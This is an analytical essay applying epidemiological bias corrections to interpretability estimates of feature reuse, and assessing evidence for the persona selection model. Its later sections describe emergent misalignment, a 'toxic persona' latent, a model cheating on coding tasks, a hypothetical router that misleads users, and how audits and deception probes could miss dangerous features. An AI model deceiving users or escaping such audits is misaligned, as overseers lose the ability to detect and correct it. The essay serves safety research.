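Epidemiologists can correct an observed percentage if they know how their tests and sampling distort it. The same corrections could work for the share of a model's features that are reused, though no published study appears to have tried this. All of these corrections need outside information, which, according to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, usually comes from validation studies.

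### Misclassified features

Suppose a dictionary finds 1,000 features, and a test such as a crosscoder calls 3% of them new. Some of those 30 are probably reused, and the test has probably called some new features reused. If ρ is the true share of new features among the 1,000, we should expect

observed share = sensitivity × ρ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − ρ)

where the part after the plus sign comes from false positives. Solving for ρ gives

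ρ = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). With a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.4, it gives 0.02/0.39, or about 5%. There would then be about 51 new features. The test would detect about 20 of them, and the other ten features it flags as new would be false positives.

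The table gives the estimated share of new features for other values, always with 3% called new. The figures are illustrative.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.4 | Sensitivity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.8% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 13% |
| 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 0.97, false positives alone would produce the observed 3%, so the estimated share is zero whatever the sensitivity. For any test that does better than chance, a lower specificity gives a negative estimate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) treat such results as a sign that the assumed values can't be right for the data.

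Small errors in specificity can therefore substantially change the result. If about 950 of the 1,000 features are reused, lowering the specificity by one percentage point adds nine or ten false positives, equal to a third of all the features the test labeled new, while lowering the sensitivity by one point loses only half a feature.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example from a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and negative if it had found two.

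Validating a test for new features would run into the same problem. Suppose researchers estimated the sensitivity of 0.4 from 100 features known to be new, and the specificity of 0.99 from 100 known to be reused. By Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, uncertainty about sensitivity would contribute a standard error of 0.6 percentage points to the estimate of 5%, while uncertainty about specificity would contribute 2.4. Reducing the 2.4 to 0.6 would require about 1,400 known reused features. Collecting more known reused features would therefore improve this estimate more than collecting new ones, even if the main concern is missed new features.

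Nobody has measured either quantity for a real base model and its chat version. Jiralerspong and Bricken could measure them only for artificial activations, because there is no ground truth for real models.

### Unequal chances of detection

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects the labels of features that researchers have found. Correcting for the features they missed requires a method from survey sampling, which Horvitz and Thompson (1952) developed for samples in which some units are likelier to be drawn than others. Each sampled unit gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of entering the sample, just as a latent with a 50% chance of reappearing stood for two features. For features with detection probabilities πᵢ, the estimate is

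true reuse share ≈ (sum of 1/πᵢ over the reused features found) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all features found)

In an earlier example with 500 reused and 500 new features, a fifth of each kind had a strong effect on behaviour. The weights recover the original numbers exactly.

| Kind of feature | Found | Detection probability | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused, strong | 80 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Reused, weak | 220 | 0.55 | 400 |
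| New, strong | 30 | 0.30 | 100 |
| New, weak | 20 | 0.05 | 400 |

Weighting changes the estimated reuse share from 86% to the correct value of 50%. But the calculation uses separate detection probabilities for new and reused features, and we don't know how much these differ. Suppose researchers knew only that they detect 55% of strong features and 30% of weak ones, averaged across new and reused features. Weighting by those figures would give a reuse share of 88%, slightly worse than no correction. Weights based on traits such as strength or frequency remove the bias only if new and reused features with the same traits are equally easy to detect.

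The method also fails for structural zeros, which are features with no chance of being detected, such as those active only in conversation when the dictionary's training text contains no conversation. If the weak new features had a detection probability of zero, none would appear in the sample, so the method could not weight them. The other three groups would still get correct weights, and the estimate would be 500 out of 600, or 83%.

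More data of the same kind doesn't help, as *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* notes for clinical trials. Researchers also can't detect the problem from their sample. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* therefore recommends a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under different assumptions about what the sample can't include.

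In a well-designed survey, statisticians know each person's chance of being selected because they set it. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) contrasts this with samples such as opt-in online surveys, where nobody knows how likely each person was to take part. Features found by a dictionary are more like the online survey, because nobody knows their chances of being found. Repeated training runs can show how often a latent reappears, but this captures only how detection depends on random starting values.

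Arruda and colleagues propose correcting for selection by simulating it instead of weighting the data. They applied this to a study of COVID-19 antibodies in Munich, where the sample was unrepresentative and many test results were missing in later rounds. They simulated many populations with known prevalence, put each through the same selection and trained a neural network to infer the prevalence from the remaining data. On 1,000 simulated datasets, the network was more accurate than weighting. On the real data the differences were modest. For example, the third-round prevalence estimate was 5.96% with the network and 6.70% with weighting.

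Interpretability researchers could do something similar, perhaps more easily than epidemiologists. They could generate artificial activations with known shares of new features, run the whole process on them from dictionary training to labelling, and see which observed share each true share produces. The correction would be wrong if the simulation made unrealistic assumptions about how often new features are active and how much they overlap with old ones.

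### Latents that nobody checks

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves easy to misjudge. One cause is verification bias. In medicine, patients who test positive usually get a more reliable follow-up test, while most who test negative don't. If researchers calculate sensitivity only from patients with a follow-up, they overlook most of the cases that the original test missed.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of a cancer screening programme with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

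A correction by Begg and Greenes extends the biopsy results to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the abnormal group is about 67 cancers, and an eighth of the normal group is 50. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, and its sensitivity was only 57%. In general,

corrected sensitivity = A / (A + B)

where A is the number of positive results times the share of checked positives that are real cases, and B is the number of negative results times the share of checked negatives that are real cases.

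Researchers who compare models also tend to check the latents that a test classifies as new. In the Gemma comparison, for example, researchers mostly examined latents that a crosscoder had classified as chat-only. Suppose a test classifies 300 of 10,000 latents as new and the rest as reused. Researchers examine all 300 and confirm that 200 are new. They also examine a random 97 of the other 9,700, so each new latent they find there represents an estimated 100. The table shows how much the corrected reuse share depends on the number of new latents in that sample.

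| New latents among the 97 | Estimated number missed | Corrected sensitivity | Estimated share of new latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 3% |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 4% |
| 4 | 400 | 33% | 6% |

If the true number missed is 200, the check will find no new latents about 13% of the time, and four or more about 14% of the time. Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published work. A study of a test for human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 122 follow-up examinations that happened to include no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered that estimate to 70%.

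The Begg–Greenes correction also requires that only the test result influences which cases get checked. Researchers would therefore have to choose at random which of the latents called reused to check. If they picked ones whose labels sounded like assistant behaviour, they would probably find more new latents than in a random sample, and the estimate of B would be too high.

Interpretability mostly lacks a reference test comparable to a biopsy. Latent scaling and steering are better evidence than a crosscoder's label, but they are also imperfect. Researchers may also use different checks for different latents, such as steering for those called new and a glance at the label for those called reused. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that following up positive results with a better test than negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

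Checking a random sample of the latents labelled as reused would take little work. Several hundred would be enough to show whether many of them represent new features, provided that the check can detect new features.

### Trying a range of plausible values

When researchers can't measure a bias, they can still calculate what the result would be for each plausible size of the bias. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) recommends doing this for a grid of values and reporting the whole grid.

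The order of corrections matters, and analysts should undo the most recent distortion first. A dictionary misses some features before anyone sorts the rest into new and reused, so the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for sorting errors, should come before the correction for missed features. Suppose 3% of the features found are classified as new, the classification has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.99, and a reused feature is five times as likely to be detected as a new one. The estimated share of new features is then 21% in the right order and 32% in the wrong one.

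The table below applies both corrections to an observed reuse share of 97%, using the earlier odds formula for missed features. The detection ratio is the probability of detecting a reused feature divided by the probability of detecting a new one.

| Test for newness | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 97% | 94% | 87% | 62% |
| Specificity 0.99, sensitivity 0.4 | 97% | 95% | 90% | 79% | 48% |
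| Specificity 0.99, sensitivity 0.1 | 88% | 78% | 64% | 41% | 15% |
| Specificity 0.97 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ratios are guesses, but each has some basis. A ratio of 0.5 could describe a study that looks hard for new features. A crosscoder's preference for shared latents would produce a ratio of roughly 2, and an advantage of 1.5 at each of four stages would produce a ratio of 5. A ratio of 20 is possible if the dictionary's training text contained little conversation.

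An observed share of 97% is therefore compatible with true shares from 15% to 100%, though not all of these are equally likely. If the dictionary's training text included plenty of conversation and the test for newness was reasonably good, the true share would probably be around 80% or more, in the upper left of the table. The values in the lower right would require a test that recognises only a tenth of the new features that researchers find, and a dictionary that misses most of the rest.

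But those two failures could easily occur together. A crosscoder that favours shared latents may give some new features no latent and merge others into latents that look shared. Lash and colleagues caution against treating related biases as independent, and doing so here would understate the chance of a very low reuse share.

Lash and colleagues also warn against choosing which biases to model by their expected direction. The streetlight argument is about biases that exaggerate reuse. An analysis limited to those would omit the bottom row of the table, where every feature called new is a false positive. That case is a realistic possibility for crosscoders with the older sparsity penalty.

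Analysts can go further and give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution, draw values at random many times, and report the spread of corrected results. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* applied this method, called probabilistic bias analysis, to correct for incomplete testing and inaccurate tests. For features, the distributions would be little more than opinion at present, so reporting the grid is more honest.

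A wide range can still be a useful result. Lash and colleagues describe more than a dozen studies that linked electromagnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia. When the studies were pooled, exposed children seemed to have about 1.7 times the usual risk, with a range of 1.3 to 2.3. Some groups called for moving power lines. When analysts allowed for plausible biases, the range easily included no effect, which was a reason to collect better evidence before acting.

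### Planted behaviours as validation data

Better evidence could come from behaviours that researchers plant by fine-tuning, as in the ten models of the Delta-Crosscoder experiments. With enough such models, the rate at which a method finds the planted behaviour would estimate its sensitivity. Researchers should record separately whether the behaviour gets a latent and whether the test classifies that latent as new, because these are different quantities in the table above.

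The estimate is useful only if planted features are as easy to find as the ones that ordinary post-training creates. Edwards and colleagues state the general requirement that sensitivity and specificity must carry over from the validation data to the main study. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), in which Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted the same behaviours in different ways and compared how easily researchers could find them.

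They used two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk by seven methods. Six of these fine-tuned a finished model on one of three kinds of data (example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers), each with or without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, they altered or added less than 2.5% of the data in the stage of OLMo's post-training that uses preference pairs. This integrated method is the closest to how a quirk might arise in ordinary post-training.

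A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so they adjusted the training until the versions showed each quirk about equally often. They tried four ways of finding the quirks. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A separate model read the descriptions and guessed the quirk without being told what to look for.

Versions that behaved alike varied widely in how easily the methods found their quirk. No ranking of the training methods held for every quirk and both models, though the integrated version was nearly always among the hardest to interpret with oracles or steering. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk easier to find in some cases and harder in others. Submarine models trained on wholly synthetic examples were harder to interpret than those trained on adapted ones. Shuffling the training data made little difference for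 the one quirk tested.

The largest difference came from distillation, in which a new model learns the quirk by imitating the replies of a model that already has it. Oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for directly trained models but only 16.3% for distilled models. When the imitated model had learned from preference pairs, the figure was 5.6%.

These are success rates for oracles, not the sensitivity of a crosscoder, but they show how much a borrowed sensitivity estimate could distort the correction. Suppose a test classifies 3% of features as new and has a specificity of 0.99. If its sensitivity is 41.1%, the corrected share of new features is 5%. If its sensitivity is 16.3%, the share is 13%, and if it is 5.6%, the share is 43%. A researcher who validated the test on one kind of planted behaviour and applied it to a model trained another way could be wrong by a factor of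 eight.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried a public sparse dictionary on 12 of the Gemma versions. They took the latents whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and counted how many had labels related to the quirk. To estimate how many would match by chance, they scored each model for the other model's quirk as well. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one of the 12 versions scored above this noise level, and only slightly. On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine versions scored above it. So the dictionary had relevant latents, but someone who didn't already know where to look would probably have missed them.

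This is weak evidence about sparse dictionaries in general. It covers one layer of one small model, and each noise level was imprecise because it came from only seven comparisons. The researchers also had not trained the dictionary on the altered models, so it could not have learned any direction that the fine-tuning created.

The model may have had few new directions to learn, since a base model already represents submarines, warfare and Italian food, and a quirk could just connect them. As with the Delta-Crosscoder's successes, the detection rate for planted behaviours therefore measures sensitivity to changes, and sensitivity to new directions could be lower.

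Most planted behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which concentrates on a single quirk. If quirks planted in ordinary post-training are harder to find, as the integrated versions suggest, validation on narrow fine-tuning will overestimate sensitivity and make the corrected share of new features too low. A better validation set would include several training methods, and researchers could run the grid over the resulting range of sensitivities.

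Planted behaviours can't be used to measure specificity, which requires comparing models that differ but have not gained any features. The models in the Delta-Crosscoder control were identical copies. One option would be to continue a base model's pretraining briefly on the same kind of text and compare the result with the original. Most of the latents classified as new by a crosscoder would then be false positives, caused by old features that had changed in strength or context. The extra training might create a few features that really are new, and counting those as false positives would make the specificity estimate slightly too low.

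## What the bias does to claims about the origin of persona and goals

Marks and colleagues' theory, the persona selection model (PSM), relies heavily on reuse. According to PSM, a person who talks to an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story that the language model is writing. The model learned its characters in pretraining, from real people, fictional villains and earlier AI systems. Post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits and goals then largely determine what the AI assistant does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

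They support it with evidence from how fine-tuning generalises, how assistants behave and what interpretability research has found. Feature selection can distort only the interpretability evidence. Part of that evidence is that dictionaries transfer between base and post-trained models, which is weak evidence about rare features. The rest concerns particular features that seem to link the Assistant to characters from pretraining. For example, Templeton and colleagues found latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active when people in ordinary text show those traits. Adding these latents to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations made the assistant show them too. Later studies go further, and they selected features in quite different ways.

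### The toxic persona latent

In emergent misalignment, a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may start to say it wants to harm humans. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers produced this effect in GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of bad advice on a subject such as health or car maintenance, then looked for latents that could explain it.

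They used a dictionary trained on the base model because they expected the representations behind this kind of generalisation to form in pretraining. They kept the 1,000 of its 2.1 million latents whose activity rose most after the fine-tuning, measured on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

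The strongest latent is a "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. Marks and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the model towards a type of character it already knew, rather than creating misalignment from scratch.

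Because the dictionary came from the base model, every latent in this search dated from pretraining. Suppose fine-tuning created a new direction for malice, with a cosine of 0.6 to the toxic persona direction and no overlap with any other latent. When the new feature was active at strength 5, the toxic persona latent would activate at strength 3, and a component of length 4 would go into the reconstruction error. The error would contain 64% of the new feature's squared strength, but the researchers would see only that an old latent had become more active. Subtracting the old direction might well also reduce the misbehaviour.

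The steering results on the original GPT-4o are better evidence of reuse, because that model had no fine-tuning on bad advice. Its later layers could already turn an existing direction into malicious answers. The search could also have found no latents with strong effects, so finding ten is a success for PSM. The change from fine-tuning also seems to have been shallow, since about 120 examples of secure code reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Reuse is therefore the more likely explanation of emergent misalignment.

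These results are weaker evidence about ordinary post-training, which is longer and much broader. The OpenAI researchers expected standard SAEs to work partly because their fine-tuning was brief, and they suggest that studying longer training may require tools such as crosscoders. The ten latents also don't fully explain the misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, and no single latent reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours in any of the misaligned models.

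Selecting latents by their labels adds another filter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. For each subject of bad advice, they listed the 200 latents whose activity rose most and the 200 whose activity fell most. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like single tokens or the structure of the prompt. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 latents per model for steering, preferring those whose labels mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or refusal. A fifth of these candidates could induce misalignment. How much a latent's activity changed did not predict how well steering with it worked.

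As a control, they steered three of the models with random latents from the same lists. At the best steering strength, these produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents they chose. Labels are therefore a useful guide to which single latents matter. But many small changes in latents with uninteresting labels could still matter together, and a direction that no latent represents has no label.

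Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activates the latents that cause misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents, as PSM would predict. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. So even if a feature dates from pretraining, the behaviour may depend on something else, such as the format of the answers or the phrasing of machine-written text.

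### Persona vectors

Marks and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. These persona vectors don't come from a dictionary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations from responses that show the trait and those from responses that don't.

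Rare features are less of a problem for this method, because researchers can generate as many examples as they need. But someone has to name the trait first, and the model has to be able to show it on request. Traits that meet both conditions probably come disproportionately from pretraining, because people have been writing about them for centuries. The same book describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality traits, which psychologists developed to describe people. Such a list would leave out a drive with no human counterpart.

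Chen and colleagues found that the same vectors account for changes in character caused by both prompts and fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning selects among existing characters, much as a prompt does. This argument doesn't depend on a sparse dictionary, so it is still fairly good evidence that fine-tuning works this way for the traits Chen and colleagues tested.

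A second argument does depend on a dictionary. The evil vector decomposes into SAE latents for psychological manipulation, insults, conspiracy theories and similar subjects, which are active on pretraining text about those subjects. Marks and colleagues treat this as evidence that persona vectors consist of concepts from pretraining. But latents for pretraining concepts can also approximate a new direction, so the strength of this evidence depends on how closely they match the evil vector.

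Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted three persona vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared each one with all 131,072 latents in their crosscoder. The last column below is the squared cosine.

| Persona vector | Highest cosine with any latent | Share of squared length that this latent accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.38 | 14% |
| Evil | 0.35 | 12% |
| Hallucinating | 0.26 | 7% |

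The best match among the same number of random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.07, so the overlap is probably real. But no latent comes close to matching any of the vectors.

One explanation is that a trait like evil combines many narrower features. Eleven perpendicular latents, each with a cosine of 0.3 to the trait's vector, would reproduce it almost completely. A steering experiment by Jiralerspong and Bricken also supports this explanation. They used the shared latents closest to Llama's sycophantic vector to build a corresponding vector for Qwen3 8B. Steering with it made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, so these latents must have captured a good part of the trait.

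The dictionary might also lack some of the features in the vectors, and a difference between averages can include incidental properties, such as tone. The cosines aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They also can't show whether the traits are new, because the crosscoder compared two chat models and no base model. They do show that a researcher could read every label in a large dictionary without finding a single latent that corresponds to one of these traits, which is a problem for anyone who counts latents to estimate how much of a persona is reused.

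### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, also worked without a dictionary. With help from Claude, they drew up a list of 275 roles, ranging from consultants to ghosts. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each role, and calculated the average activation for each role. The main direction along which these averages varied had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. They define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

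Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether the axis dates from pretraining. They had the base version of Gemma 2 27B process the responses that the chat version had written in each role, and the main directions were nearly identical in the two versions. They also used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards professions such as therapist and consultant and away from religious purposes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly derives from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

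This is probably the best interpretability evidence for PSM, because it doesn't depend on which features a dictionary happens to find. But both tests detect old structure better than new structure. A base model has to represent whether a passage sounds like a consultant or a ghost in order to predict what comes next, so we would expect to find similar main directions even if post-training had added a good deal to the Assistant. Similarly, in the steering test, if half of the axis's squared length were a new component that had no effect on the base model, the old half could still push the base model's completions towards therapists.

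The list of roles is also a filter, because behaviour that none of the roles involves would have little effect on the averages. Lu and colleagues think the list is incomplete. The main directions explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations when the models respond to ordinary users. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the responses, which is plausible, but it could also include structure from post-training. They did not study reasoning models, so we can't tell from their results whether extensive reinforcement learning leaves the axis intact.

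### Which claims survive the bias

The bias most weakens claims about how much of a model is reused, because the observed share of reused features means little without an independent estimate of how much easier those features are to detect.

The bias is much less of a problem for claims that a particular feature matters. Steering can show that the toxic persona latent affects behaviour, however many other features the dictionary missed. Lu and colleagues found that keeping activations within a normal range along the Assistant Axis reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on capability tests. The axis clearly affects how these models behave, wherever it came from.

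Selection can exaggerate the size of such effects, though. The strongest of 1,000 latents will usually look somewhat stronger than it is, because luck partly determines which one ranks first. Researchers can also exaggerate an effect by choosing an unnaturally high steering strength. In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues found a latent that produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice produced them at most 35% of the time. The latent is evidently powerful, but this result doesn't show how much of fine-tuning's effect went through it.

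A latent that can cause a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that caused it in a particular model, so subtracting the latent from a misaligned model is a better test than using it to induce misalignment. The two tests did not always agree. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the latents that were best at inducing misalignment did not reliably remove it across subjects.

The behavioural evidence for PSM doesn't depend on dictionaries. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. When the OpenAI researchers rewarded a reasoning model for writing insecure code, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining data itself. More descriptions of badly behaved AI made the finished assistant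 behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Their experiment comes closest to a controlled test of where an assistant's character comes from, and undetected features can't bias it.

Behavioural evidence also has a selection problem, because people tend to report striking examples. PSM is also compatible with many examples that seem to count against it. When an assistant makes a mistake that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the underlying model's limited abilities. Each such explanation is reasonable, but together they make the theory harder to refute. A fairer test would record predictions in advance and check them against a random sample of an assistant's behaviour.

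There is therefore a good case that pretraining shapes the Assistant, even without evidence from dictionaries. The claim that pretraining supplies nearly everything matters most for an assistant's goals, but the case for it is much weaker.

### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an AI assistant's agency belongs to the Assistant persona. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. On one view, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the model is like a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

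They also describe an intermediate possibility, a router, a simple mechanism that post-training might create for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when a user asks about the Olympics. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob really doesn't know, but the system as a whole still misleads the user.

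Dictionaries could easily miss a router because it might consist of a few features that are active on very few tokens and have no familiar name. Finding so few features would hardly change the reuse share, even though the router would determine which character the user was talking to. A perfectly accurate reuse share would therefore still not answer the question about goals.

One behavioural experiment suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. In one case, heads meant a task the Assistant prefers and tails meant one it dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's message rather than the Assistant's reply. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the base model usually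 gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The language model might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle which explanation is right.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect agency outside the persona. Networks that start with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that greatly scaling up post-training will create more opportunities for agency outside any persona. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that PSM did not become a worse guide to assistants during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

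### What reinforcement learning and reasoning training add

The tool-use experiments of Shportko and colleagues show how hard it is to tell what reinforcement learning has added. They steered the trained version of Qwen2.5-3B with one latent reserved for that version, which greatly increased correct tool choices. But they didn't steer the base model, so the result doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability. They explicitly don't claim that it did, and they didn't check how well the base model could use tools with a carefully chosen prompt.

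The latents shared by both models also carried information about tool use. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders and replaced the base model's activations with each crosscoder's reconstruction. This raised the base model's rate of correct tool choices from zero to an average of 6.8% without fine-tuning, although the model never produced the required format. Steering the trained model with 38 shared latents improved tool choices by 62.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 65 points gained by steering with the single reserved latent.

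The base model may already have partly represented which tool suits a request. Shportko and colleagues think joint training also spread the trained version's ability into the shared latents. If they are right, a latent can be shared without having been reused from the base model, and counting shared latents would overstate how much of the trained model comes from pretraining.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, use a method in which old and new features don't compete for latents. They replace the feed-forward part of every layer in a reasoning model, which processes each token separately, with the corresponding part of the base model. They then train a sparse dictionary, called an adapter, to supply what is missing:

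reasoning model's feed-forward output ≈ base model's feed-forward output + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The base model's own computation needs no latents, so each latent should correspond to something that training changed. In the main case study, which used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a language model classified only about 9% of the latents as related to distinctive reasoning behaviour, 37% as related to technical subjects, and 48% as resembling features that one might find in any language model.

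The table shows what happened on average across four benchmarks when they removed each group from the full adapter.

| Latents removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical subjects | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | −2.7 | −2,240 |

The second and third groups together account for 60% of the lost accuracy, assuming the effects are additive. A researcher who examined only the latents with reasoning labels would therefore miss more than half of what made the model more accurate. This is direct evidence that selecting latents by label can distort an account of what training changed.

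Hu, Ward and colleagues also traced the model's self-interruptions, such as "wait", to about 2.5% of the latents. Removing these latents from the adapter reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved response length, without lowering accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. In the cases they traced, the latents that promote "wait" drew mainly on the base model's representations, and no latent in the adapter seemed to check the answer. Training had apparently connected existing representations to a new output, which fits PSM fairly well.

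However, the method can't show whether the representations a latent responds to were already in the base model or arose during training, and it doesn't explain changes to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model learned by imitating a larger model's written reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning creates. Neither this study nor the tool-use experiments looked for goals, so the lack of reported new goals is weak evidence that none formed.

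### Whether audits of model internals will stay tractable

Marks and colleagues conclude from PSM that developers will probably still be able to audit a model by examining its internals. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. A model should represent a deceptive Assistant much as it represents deceptive people in pretraining text, which would give auditors plenty of examples to work with. The relevant traits should also be active while the model is running, as the toxic persona latent was.

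The essay's claim about auditing is the most vulnerable to bias in which features researchers find. PSM could be broadly right even if researchers had missed many new features, but an audit could fail because they missed a single feature, if that feature caused the dangerous behaviour.

Auditors may also struggle to judge from their successes how much they are missing. In a hypothetical case, audits catch 90% of the dangerous behaviours that depend on reused features but only 10% of those that depend on new ones.

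| Dangerous behaviours that depend on reused features | Behaviours caught | Caught behaviours that depend on reused features |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 99% |
| 60% | 58% | 93% |

In the second case, the audits miss 42% of dangerous behaviours instead of 18%. But in both cases, nearly all the behaviours auditors catch depend on reused features, so their experience would seem to confirm that dangerous behaviour is built from such features.

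The top-down methods that Marks and colleagues describe partly address this problem. Researchers using these methods start from a hypothesis, such as that the model is being deceptive, and look for signs of it. Before releasing a model, Anthropic monitors probes for traits that researchers have chosen, including deception and awareness of being tested. A probe for a feature known from pretraining can keep working no matter how many other features the dictionaries miss.

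The OpenAI experiments give this reply some support, because monitoring a known feature gave a warning that the main behavioural test did not. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and likewise scored 0%.

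The researchers had found the toxic persona latent with prompts that elicited a known problem, so they repeated the first step of the search using only the fine-tuning data. It and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 whose activity rose most. They don't know how well an unsupervised method would work for the next step, finding which latents cause misbehaviour.

Monitoring known features protects only against dangers that involve those features. In the Olympics example, a deception probe might detect the version of Alice who lies but have nothing to detect when the model switches to Bob. Developers could test this by training models to mislead users in both ways and checking whether a probe that detects the first also detects the second. If it doesn't, a negative result from such probes would be evidence that the Assistant isn't lying, but not that the whole system is honest.
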